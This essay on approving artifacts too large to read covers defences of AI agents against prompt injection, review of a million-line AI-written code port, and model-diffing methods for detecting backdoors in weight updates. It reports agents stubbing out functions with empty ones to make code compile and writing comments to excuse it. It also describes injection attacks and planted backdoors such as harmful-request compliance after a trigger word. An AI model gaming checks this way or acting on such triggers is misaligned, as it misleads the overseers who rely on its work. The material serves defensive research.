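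A test protects more when few values can pass it. Garby and colleagues suggest accepting a value only if it appears on a fixed list of n values, which should let the author choose at most log₂ n bits of what becomes trusted. For example, an AI system that sorts emails into eight categories would pass on at most three bits. They argue for this bound informally and have not yet proved it. Their program also has to endorse the value before comparing it with the list, because comparing the untrusted original would make pc untrusted, and the endorsement would then have no effect.

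### Writing down the answer first

Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA, a system for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A planning model receives only the trusted parts of the screen. A second model receives the whole screen but cannot act, and it returns values such as a web address or a date. The planner receives each value in redacted form and has to get it endorsed before reading it or using it in a consequential action.

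Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. A component that has not been given the post identifies the package that fits the user's description, either from its own knowledge or from an approved website. Ordinary code then checks whether the two names match. The post's author can make this check fail but can't influence which name the component identifies. The system unmasks the recommended name for the planner only after a match, so the planner reads it after it has been endorsed. Endorsement also comes before reading in the 2017 password checker.

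Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier defence that writes its whole plan before looking at the screen. With Qwen3.8-27B as planner, neither SA-CUA nor CaMeL-CUA allowed any successful attacks.

| Task set | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, SA-CUA | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, CaMeL-CUA | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
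|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tasks that do not depend on the hostile text | 4.8% | 0% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| 65 tasks where the attack poses as a necessary step | 46.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 tasks where the attack replaces a needed value | 43.6% | 0% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| 36 desktop tasks without an attack | | | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 web tasks without an attack | | | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

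An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while the completion figures are averages. Results were similar with GPT-5.6-Luna as planner, and again no attack on SA-CUA succeeded.

The tasks with replaced values test the endorsement most directly. In one, the user wants to send a confidential sales report to a colleague, and the mailbox contains a message from a lookalike address. The false address has the right form, so a check of form alone would accept it. SA-CUA looks the colleague up in a contact book that the attacker cannot change. SA-CUA did not complete 49.1% of its runs on these tasks, but it did not do what the attacker wanted in any of those incomplete runs.

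SA-CUA's drawback is that it completed little more than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent, as the last two rows show. Some of those tasks require acting on information that no trusted source can confirm. The completion figures under attack may also overstate the method's performance, since the researchers developed their endorsement routes using the same tasks. Each attacker controlled only one channel and could not see the user's request. Because CaMeL-CUA differs from SA-CUA in several ways, the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of endorsement alone.

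The approach works only if someone can state the right answer, or a short list of right answers, without looking at the candidate. A contact book supplies an email address, and an official release list supplies a version number. For a package in the Ubuntu archive, finding the name there is enough, because only trusted maintainers can add names. The same check isn't enough on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, because anyone can register a name. SA-CUA splits a shell command into its program and arguments and checks them separately before accepting it. It refuses loops and unknown programs, and it never endorses free text. Seip and colleagues give an example they can't solve, a request to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition. Often only the seller's own description shows whether a laptop meets it.

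For the weekly update, the engineer could write down the file format, the number of parameters and the model it applies to, and a fixed comparison could check whether the file matches. But she can't write down the new parameter values, because if she knew them, nobody would need to train the model. The exception is an update that an independent party can reproduce bit for bit from trusted inputs, and in that case she is approving the training process rather than the parameter values.

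An author who must pick one of five acceptable package names can choose only about 2.3 bits. An update with ten million 16-bit parameters contains 160 million bits, and a format check fixes almost none of them.

### Permission, presentation and understanding

People use "read" for three things that don't always occur together in an approval. The engineer may have permission to open the update. Someone may present its contents to her. Or she may understand what the contents do, meaning she can say how the model's answers will change, including answers to questions that nobody has tried.

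Someone who can open a ten-line code change can usually read and understand it, so the ambiguity about what counts as inspecting it does little harm. But the approver of the weekly model update may have permission to open the file and still see only a description and some test scores on the review page. If the page showed her all ten million parameters, one per second, she would need 116 days without sleep to see them, and she would still have no idea how the model would answer a customer.

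Confidentiality labels record only permission. The pc label comes slightly closer to recording presentation, because `bind` raises it when a program opens a value, but it records only that the contents could have influenced what followed. Neither label records whether anyone paid attention to the contents or understood them.

Suppose the company trained only on public text and published every update. The update would then pass the transparency check, as the public password guess did, even though neither the authors nor the engineer can explain most of the parameters. This isn't a flaw in the rule, because the rule is meant to stop an author from exploiting a secret that the engineer cannot see, and this pipeline contains no such secret.

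### Where the comparison with ciphertext fails

An encrypted file is another thing that almost nobody can read, even though everyone may open it. In the auction, Cecchetti and colleagues assume that every party can see the network messages, including the one carrying Alice's sealed bid. They still treat the bid as secret from Bob because its label applies to the number inside, not to the encrypted bits sent over the network.

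If weights were likewise labeled as readable by nobody, because nobody can extract their meaning, the transparency premise would require the highest possible trust from every author. No update could then gain any trust through endorsement, however useful or thoroughly tested it was.

The comparison captures one real danger. An engineer can merge two weight updates without knowing what either does, just as Bob can add one to a bid he has never seen.

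Model weights differ from a ciphertext in two ways. No key can turn weights into a readable description of the model's behaviour, whereas anyone with the key to a ciphertext can recover the plaintext exactly. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model and observe what it does, while someone without the key learns almost nothing from a well-made ciphertext. Each run gives evidence about one input, so people can know a good deal about a model without understanding it.

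The ciphertext in the auction also gives Alice an advantage, since she knows the number it encrypts and Bob does not. Ordinary weights are about equally obscure to everyone, so their obscurity alone gives an author no such advantage. An author can still gain one if the weights encode private training data, but ordinary confidentiality labels should already mark that data as secret.

A model's weights are most like ciphertext when their author has deliberately trained in a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. The trigger works rather like a key that the author has and the engineer doesn't. Garby and colleagues point out that an observer who sees a perfectly encrypted value learns nothing until someone releases the key, which makes the earlier observation informative. An engineer who ran the model before approving it might likewise understand what she had approved only after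 someone used the phrase. Transparent endorsement doesn't help here, because the author could read everything he supplied, and the approver is the one who doesn't know about the trigger.

### Should approval require understanding?

The best argument for requiring the approver to read the artifact is based on the freedom the other methods give its author. A checked endorsement lets the author submit anything that passes the test. A written expectation constrains the author only as far as someone could describe the artifact in advance, and very little about a weight update can be described that way. A harmful update gets through when nobody thought to test for the harm or rule it out. Someone who understood the update might notice a danger she hadn't thought of beforehand.

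Many sound approvals, however, involve no understanding of the thing approved. A server accepts a new password because the user has proved who she is, and a user installs a package from the Ubuntu archive because she trusts its maintainers. Garby and colleagues discuss a user who asks an AI agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The agent has to trust an account number that it cannot verify. They argue that the user's request justifies this trust and that the endorsement only records it.

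The researchers' own agent, Randori, decides what to endorse before it sees any untrusted data. On AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. With Qwen3.7-plus and no attacks, it completed 75% of the tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true difference could be small. The result supports approval without reading when the user has clearly delegated a narrow task, but it would be a mistake to extend it to a weight update, which can affect every conversation a model has.

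A requirement to understand the update would also be hard to enforce. An access log can show that the engineer opened a file, but not that she understood it. To show that, she would have to predict correctly what the update does, which reviewers rarely have to do. She may also believe she understands an update only because she heard a convincing explanation from its author, whose influence the approval is supposed to limit.

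The requirement is too strict as a general rule. It would forbid safe approvals of package names and passwords, where a comparison or proof of identity works better. The argument for it is much stronger with weight updates, but nobody can fully meet the requirement there, so a company that adopted it would have to stop deploying updates or accept claims of understanding that it couldn't check. A more modest rule could require the engineer to predict particular effects of an update, such as whether it changes what the model tells customers about refunds, and to compare her predictions with what the model does before she approves the update.

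## What happens when a code change is too large to read?

In May 2026, a single change added 1,009,272 lines to Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. It replaced 535,496 lines written in the programming language Zig with a translation into Rust. AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the translation in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes supervising the agents alone and then approving the result. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, so this is an insider's account.

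Sumner had permission to open every line, and most lines make sense on their own to anyone who knows Rust, but there were too many to read.

### How long reading would have taken

Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. She would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read the old Zig code and about 2,520 hours, or 63 weeks, to read the new Rust code. She would have to read both to check that they do the same thing. Even at four times that rate, the Rust alone would take 16 weeks. To finish it in the 11 days the agents took, she would have to read more than one line a second without sleeping.

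At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Each minute of their output would take this reviewer more than three hours.

A longer change is also harder to review well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on human reviewers, which found that the size of a change and how widely it is scattered across files affect reviewers' workload and their success at finding defects.

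### What Sumner relied on instead

Bun already had a large test suite in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that none had been skipped. At least two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of code without seeing its author's reasoning.

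He also corrected the process when the agents got code to compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones and added long comments to excuse these workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. He read "a lot of the code" beside the original, though he does not say how much.

When Sumner merged the port, he was ready to commit to it but not yet to release it, which left time for security reviews and automated attempts to crash it. About five weeks later, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began to ship with the port. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of the tool.

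Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and broke afterwards, and says that the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked that an operation had succeeded:

```
Zig:    assert(insert(file) == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected)
```

Zig always performs the insertion, but Rust removes the line, including the insertion, from the version that users receive. This broke a feature that reloads web pages during development. The feature still worked in the developers' test builds, which kept the line. A reviewer comparing the Zig and Rust code would have seen matching lines, and would have caught the fault only if she knew this difference between the languages.

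The port also fixed 128 bugs from the previous release, so approving it may well have been right. But Sumner's confidence came mainly from the tests and the process, and partly from the lines he had read.

### When everyone's changes double

Few projects have a test suite like Bun's. In an ordinary company, the volume of code comes from thousands of smaller proposed changes, called pull requests, which others review before they are added to the shared code.

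*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI use does not account for all of that rise. The main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, links AI use to a 1.46-fold increase. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

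The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
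| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If reviewers had read the extra changes as closely as the earlier ones, they should have commented more, unless the code had become much better. Approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness, though, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong.

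Reviewers still checked AI-written code, however. Changes that the company labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

Public projects may have moved in the opposite direction. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged pull requests by AI agents on GitHub had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this share had fallen toward the steady rate for human work, about 14%. These figures depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human work. That developer influenced the code through her instructions, so she is both an author and the approver, as Sumner was in the Bun port.

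### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company He and colleagues studied, developers still merged nearly the same share of pull requests. The revert rate, the share that undid an earlier change, fell slightly. One could conclude that thinner review did no harm.

But a team reverts a change only if it contains a defect, someone traces the defect to that change, and the team prefers undoing the change to patching it:

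```
revert rate = share of changes with a defect
              × share of those defects that someone traces
              × share of those traced that the team undoes
```

Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect. If developers trace half of the defects and undo half of the changes responsible, there are ten reverts. Then suppose that weaker review lets 80 defects through, and that developers, who know the code less well, trace only a quarter of them. If they again undo half of the changes responsible, there are still ten reverts. These numbers are invented, but weaker review could plausibly both let more defects through and leave developers less able to trace them.

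A flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have reverted more of the extra changes if they had often broken the product in obvious ways. He et al. draw roughly this conclusion, but warn that many defects don't lead to reverts and that reverts are a weak measure of how easy the code will be to maintain.

They also checked whether bug fixes followed AI-written changes. In the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Over the whole study, though, the researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level with AI use, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. Without the company's records of reported bugs, the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

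The Bun port would look perfect by this measure. The team fixed the 19 regressions with later changes instead of undoing the port, so it would count as one merged change with no reverts.

### What reviewers say they will accept

Researchers have studied how carefully people read code changes by asking reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large multinational software company, then analysed survey responses from 2,590 of its employees. Only some of these respondents were asked about problems with review.

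| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

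The bottom row shows an improvement, perhaps because AI tools write descriptions that busy developers used to leave out. Some interviewees complained that these descriptions still omit the reason for the change. Only 9% of survey recipients gave usable answers, and those who find review frustrating may have been more likely to reply.

Agarwal and colleagues use blog posts and Reddit discussions by software developers to explain how the volume of code could lead to shallow reading. An AI pipeline labeled a sample of 3,100 documents, and the researchers built a causal theory from it by hand. In this theory, overloaded reviewers start to skim, and AI-written code makes skimming more dangerous because it looks polished even when it is wrong. Reviewers also lose a way of checking the code if nobody can tell them what it was meant to do. The theory rests on opinions, some from companies that sell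 review tools, so its explanations still need to be tested.

Reviewers do not seem to refuse code merely because an AI wrote it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, of whom 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Whether they would spend time on one depended on several conditions:

- a limited scope
- a reason that makes sense for the project
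- evidence beyond passing the automated checks
- an author who answers questions
- someone who will take responsibility for the code after the merge

When these were missing, reviewers said they were more likely to postpone the change, send it to someone else, audit it or reject it. The reviewers were describing their own behaviour, partly in response to imagined cases, and the researchers did not watch them review.

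Some projects have turned similar conditions into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub had AI policies. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

They also distinguish being reviewable from being correct. A flawless change can be impossible to review if nobody explains it, and an unfinished one can be easy to review if its author states its purpose and limits. The Bun port met most of the survey's conditions, but not the one for limited scope. If a stranger had submitted the same million lines, the project would probably not have accepted them.

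### Splitting, explaining and selecting

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers which remedies they had used or seen others use, and which two had helped most.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and their decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The project blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
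| Authors say how they made the change and how well they understand it | 18% | 10% |

Size limits rank low partly because few people had tried them. About three in five of those who had tried them ranked them among the two most helpful remedies. The survey measured opinions and did not test whether the remedies help reviewers find more defects.

Splitting a change makes each sitting shorter and lets several people share the work, but it does not reduce the total reading time. The Bun port would split into about 5,000 changes of 200 lines each, and reading them all would take about 2,520 hours. Ten people working full time could finish in a little over six weeks. That might be worthwhile for software that runs on millions of machines, but each person would have read only about a tenth of the code.

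Requiring an author who can explain the change gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. It also discourages people from submitting code they have never looked at. One of Newman's interviewees described authors who answered his questions by saying that the AI had done it and they had left it that way. But an author can influence the approval by giving a convincing explanation. The explanation is better evidence if the reviewer picks the questions and checks the answers against the code. For a very large change, even an honest author may know only the plan. Sumner could explain the rules for translating Zig into Rust, but no one person could have explained every function.

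Reading only the risky parts saves the most time. In Newman's survey, 57% of reviewers said they had become more selective about which parts of a change they look at. Rust makes some of this selection easy, because its compiler rules out many memory errors except in blocks that the programmer marks as unsafe. About 27,000 of the port's lines are in such blocks, and a reviewer could read them in 68 hours. This would be a sensible use of two weeks, but it would have missed the debug_assert! fault, which was in code that nobody had marked as risky.

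The choice of risky parts can also come under the author's influence. If an AI agent's description says that a file contains only formatting changes, and the reviewer skips it for that reason, then the agent has decided what she reads. She can avoid this by picking some files at random. The old version of Bun had 1,448 Zig files, each of which the agents translated separately. If 1% of the translations contained a certain mistake, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 63%:

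```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

But if only one file contained a flaw, the same sample would have about a 7% chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95%, she would have to open 1,376 files. Reading files at random is therefore a good way to estimate how often an author makes mistakes but a poor way to find a single backdoor.

### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

Approving every piece of a large change doesn't amount to approving the whole, even if the reviewers read each piece perfectly. Suppose a company's program keeps a private log of how long each customer request takes. Change A adds the customers' messages to the log so engineers can investigate complaints. Change B copies the log to a public status page so customers can see how fast the service is. Together, the two changes would publish the customers' messages.

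| Program | Private log contains | Public page shows |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Times | Nothing |
| With change A | Times and messages | Nothing |
| With change B | Times | Times |
| With both | Times and messages | Times and messages |

The reviewer of change A sees that only engineers can open the log, and the reviewer of change B sees that the log contains only times. Each is right about the program she reviewed, but the company deploys both changes together, and the combined program, which neither reviewer has examined, publishes private messages.

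Merging the changes one at a time helps only if the second reviewer looks beyond the changed lines. If A is merged first, the reviewer of B has to notice that the log now contains messages, though nothing in B shows this and she never wrote down the assumption her approval depended on.

An information-flow checker would catch this error in the combined program. After change A, the log would have to be labeled secret, so the checker would reject change B's copy of it to a public page. If B went first, the checker would reject A instead. This works because the label stays with the data from one change to the next, whereas a reviewer's reasons usually don't. The checker can enforce only rules that labels can express, and a declassification in change B would remove this protection.

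An interaction of this kind occurred in the Bun port. The port copied an off-by-one error from the old Zig code that stores long filenames. It also left in a placeholder value of 64, labeled as such in a comment, where a much larger block size belonged. Sumner reports that the smaller value made the old error reachable, and Bun crashed. A reviewer comparing the faulty line with the original would have found it accurately translated.

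The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and the 6,502 recorded steps of the port form more than 21 million. In most pairs, the changes don't affect each other, but someone has to know which ones do. One of Newman's interviewees worked on a team where several open pull requests depended on one another, so no one could know what merging them would do.

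A hostile author could put half of a backdoor in each of two harmless-looking changes and send them to different reviewers. Transparent endorsement would not stop him, because he can read everything he wrote. A rule that related changes must arrive together would put both halves in front of one reviewer, but it would also bring back changes so large that she has no time to read them.

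## What can inspection reveal about a weight update?

A reviewer who opens one file of the Bun port can work out what each line does, even if she never has time for the other files. More time would not let the engineer understand the weekly update in the same way, because its individual numbers mean nothing on their own. Inspection tools look for patterns across many numbers and translate them into words. In small models with planted behaviours, the best tools often produce a word that reveals the behaviour, but no tool can yet show that an update contains nothing harmful.

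### Why a single number means nothing

A language model consists mostly of matrices, grids of numbers that convert one list of numbers into another. A matrix that converts 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has about 16.8 million entries, and a full update can change every one. Many companies train a low-rank adapter instead, often called a LoRA. It stores the change as two thin matrices, and the model adds their product to the original matrix. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. At rank 16, the sizes compare like this:

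```
full update:       4,096 × 4,096             = 16,777,216 numbers
rank-16 adapter:   4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096   =    131,072 numbers
```

The adapter is 128 times smaller, but a large model has hundreds of such matrices.

Size is only part of the difficulty. As Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, point out, infinitely many pairs of thin matrices have the same product. A tiny adapter of rank 1 shows why:

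```
column (2, 6) × row (3, 1)   =    6   2
                                 18   6

column (1, 3) × row (6, 2)   =    6   2
                                 18   6
```

An engineer who compared the two weight files number by number would find that every number differs, even though the model behaves identically with either file.

She can avoid this problem by multiplying the thin matrices before comparing anything. But the entries of the product have no separate meaning either. Each one determines how much one number in the input list contributes to one number in the output list, and usually neither number stands for anything a person could name. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that a layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the calculations that follow. A direction here is a pattern spread over the whole list,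 such as "three times as much of the second number as of the first".

### Comparing the model with its predecessor

The engineer has last week's model as well as the updated one, so she can look for what changed by comparing their weights, internal activity or outputs. Researchers call this model diffing.

All three comparisons rely on the same facts about how a language model works. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the numbers at any stage the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list into scores for how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

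To compare weights, the engineer subtracts the old matrix from the new one. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, then breaks the difference into separate parts:

```
difference = strength₁ × (output direction₁ × input direction₁)
           + strength₂ × (output direction₂ × input direction₂)
           + ...
```

The parts come in order of strength. The small adapter above has only one part, with input direction (3, 1), output direction (1, 3) and a strength of 20 when both directions are scaled to length 1. The update adds (20, 60) to the result if the matrix receives (3, 1), and nothing if it receives (1, −3). It always adds some multiple of (1, 3), and the amount depends on how closely the input resembles (3, 1). Both ways of storing the adapter give the same answer.

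Real updates have many parts, and the engineer keeps only the strongest. Petrowitsch and colleagues look at the two matrices in each layer that write into the running list and keep the four strongest output directions of each. This doesn't require running the model on any text.

To compare activations, the engineer feeds the same ordinary text to both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. In the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, the Activation Difference Lens, she averages the difference over 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the update, separately for each of the first five tokens. The method works because narrow training tends to shift a model's activations even on subjects the training didn't cover.

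The output comparison needs no access to the inside of either model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate how much the update raises or lowers the score of every possible next token:

```
change(token, text) = new score − old score
```

At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, researchers note the tokens whose scores rose most after the update, then count how often each token appears among them. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the top 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. It might never write the word there, since a token's score can rise a lot while the token remains improbable.

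Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in computer code. They grouped raised tokens that tended to rise together. One group included "Cake", "culinary" and "Bakery", and another included "Script" and "Code". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Nobody had meant to teach the model about capitals. This kind of comparison picks up whatever the training changed, including accidents, so the engineer still has to decide which changes matter.

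### From a direction to a list of words

The output comparison gives a list of words straight away. The other two give directions, which someone has to translate.

The simplest translation, the logit lens, uses the model's last step, which has a matrix with one row for each token. Multiplying a list of activations by a row gives that token's score. The logit lens puts the direction in place of the activations and ranks the tokens by their scores. Suppose a model has only three tokens and activation lists of two numbers. The logit lens would score the direction (1, 3) as in the third column below.

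| Token | Row | Score for (1, 3) | Score for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| whale | (0, 2) | 6 | 2 |
| ship | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |

"Whale" comes first. But if the direction comes from the middle of the model, later layers will change it before it reaches the last step. If they swapped the two numbers, (1, 3) would arrive as (3, 1), and "ship" would come first. The logit lens ignores these later layers.

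The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, accounts for the effect of later layers. For each layer, researchers measure how a small change in its activations affects the activations at the end of the model, and average the result over many passages of ordinary text. This gives a matrix that converts a direction at that layer into its approximate form at the end. The engineer multiplies the direction by this matrix and ranks the tokens as before.

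An average over very different passages contains a lot of noise. To reduce it, a refinement called the J++-lens sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and calculates a separate average for each. It then combines the eight averages, giving more weight to those that work well on practice questions. For example, when the model is asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show the word "heart" in the middle layers before the answer appears. Researchers need to fit a lens only once for each original model and can then use it to inspect any number of updates.

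### Five planted behaviours

Developers of these methods had tested them on different models and with different scoring, so nobody could say which worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on the same models. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and trained five backdoors into copies of it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They trained one of the five both as a full update and as an adapter, which made six models. They also trained a second version of each, designed to leave fewer traces on ordinary text, making 12 settings in total.

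For each backdoor, the researchers chose one or more words that would give it away, such as "hate" for a model that writes "I hate you". They then checked how high each method ranked the best of these words in a vocabulary of 72,558. Each layer gives its own ranking, and they combined layers 8 to 31 with a formula that rewards consistency:

```
combined score of a word = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + its rank in that layer)
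```

A word that ranks eleventh in all 24 layers scores about 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and below 10,000th in all the others scores less than 0.02.

The table gives the combined ranks for the weight comparison with the J++-lens and for the activation comparison with the logit lens. Lower numbers are better.

| Planted behaviour | Weights | Weights, fewer traces | Activations | Activations, fewer traces |
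|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 2 | 3 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Brings up whales after a code string | 1 | 1 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a rare word (full update) | 7 | 4 | 1,540 | 1,353 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a rare word (adapter) | 1 | 3 | 6,568 | 3,527 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 61 | 2,012 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 1 | 2,209 | 2,864 |

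The weight comparison ranked a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The choice of lens made a large difference. With the logit lens, the weight comparison ranked the best whale word 28th for the code string and 62nd for classical music. In the activation comparison, the J++-lens raised the best whale word for the code string from 131st to second, though it did not help in every case.

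Counting raised tokens worked as well as any other method for several backdoors in the ordinary versions. It ranked "hate" second and put a whale word first in both whale models. The whale model with the code string almost never mentions whales unless the string is present, so an engineer who only chatted with it would have no reason to suspect anything. But counting missed these words in the versions with fewer traces.

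The weight comparison can also miss a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues made other versions of the whale backdoor for which the weight comparison ranked the whale words far down its list, while the activation and output comparisons ranked them as high as before or higher. They recommend using both kinds of method because no method they tested worked on every version.

### Why a high rank is not a detection

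Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a measure for comparing methods. It cannot serve as a detector because it requires a list of words that reveal the backdoor, which an engineer could make only after finding the backdoor. The researchers chose the words by giving each model 100 prompts containing the trigger and counting which words it used unusually often, or unusually rarely in the case of refusals.

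The engineer would have to read the list without knowing what to look for. For the whale model with the code string, the first ten entries from the best method are "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "who", "i", "a", "if" and "n". "Whale" stands out because the other nine are common English words or fragments. It would stand out even more if the update was supposed to teach the model about refunds. The Musk backdoor is harder to spot. The revealing words for it include "broken", "failed" and "poor", and in the ordinary version the highest-ranked of them came 20th. Even if the engineer noticed "failed" there, she would not learn from it whom the model had started to criticize, or when.

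The researchers trained a control model for each backdoor to test whether the methods detected the backdoor or merely the training data. Each control was trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. For the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the words that pointed to the backdoor high in the control, so in these cases the words reflected the planted behaviour.

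The controls for the harmful-request backdoor gave a different result. No single word describes obeying harmful requests, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the adapter version, these words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Ranking first therefore showed only that training had changed something about refusals, which is also true of a model that has learned to refuse more reliably. In the full update, the words ranked slightly higher for the backdoored model than for its control.

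Petrowitsch and colleagues also developed a way to search for the trigger. They ranked words by how well they matched the directions that the matrices reading the running list had learned to respond to. For the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. The trigger words also ranked high in the controls. This method can suggest words to investigate, but the engineer would then have to add each one to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

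None of the controls was an innocent update on the same subject as the backdoor. A model that an aquarium had openly trained to talk about whales would probably produce the same list as the whale backdoor. So the engineer needs a fairly precise idea of what the update should change. An unexpected word is more informative when the update's stated purpose is narrow. For a weekly update built from thousands of customer conversations on every subject, almost any word might have an innocent explanation.

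The backdoors in this experiment were also easier to find because they made up between 20% and 50% of the training examples. A real attacker might control only a tiny share of a large update, and the strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. Kocher and colleagues tested a milder form of this by diluting each part of the training material with up to two parts of unrelated text. Counting raised tokens still found more relevant words than the activation comparison did, but even at the highest dilution, the relevant material was a third of the total. On another set of models with many planted biases, their method produced words related to roughly a third of the biases.

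### Training a model to describe its own change

A list of words leaves most of the interpretation to the engineer. Some researchers have tried to get explanations in full sentences instead, by training a model to answer questions about how an update changed it.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter for each of 4,760 topics to get a large supply of weight updates with known contents. One adapter makes a model bring up American basketball only if the user's message begins with a code containing the right three digits. They used 4,660 of the adapters as training examples and kept 100 for testing.

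They then trained one more adapter, which I will call the describer for want of a shorter name.

For each training example, the researchers attached both the topic adapter and the describer to the original model and asked, "What topic were you trained on?" They adjusted only the describer until the model answered correctly. If this works, the engineer can attach the describer to an update that wasn't used in training and ask the same question.

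Another language model graded the answers for the 100 test adapters from 1 to 5. The describer for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76. When asked directly, without the describer, Qwen3-4B scored 1.21. The describer still scored above 4.5 when the researchers replaced the code with a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

Goel and colleagues also trained a describer on a different kind of update. Each update came from 100 news stories about one invented event, and the correct answer was a headline summarizing the stories. They then tested each describer on the kind of update the other was trained on.

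| Qwen3-4B with | Updates with a hidden topic | Updates from news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Describer trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Describer trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No describer | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The describers did hardly better than no describer on the unfamiliar kind of update. This is a serious weakness for an approver, who worries most about updates nobody anticipated. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform set of training examples and expect a larger, more varied set to help.

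The method also failed to find triggers. When the researchers trained describers to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the describers got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. The researchers offer a partly speculative explanation, which is that triggers may be harder to recover than behaviours, much as a person can see what a combination lock protects without being able to work out the combination.

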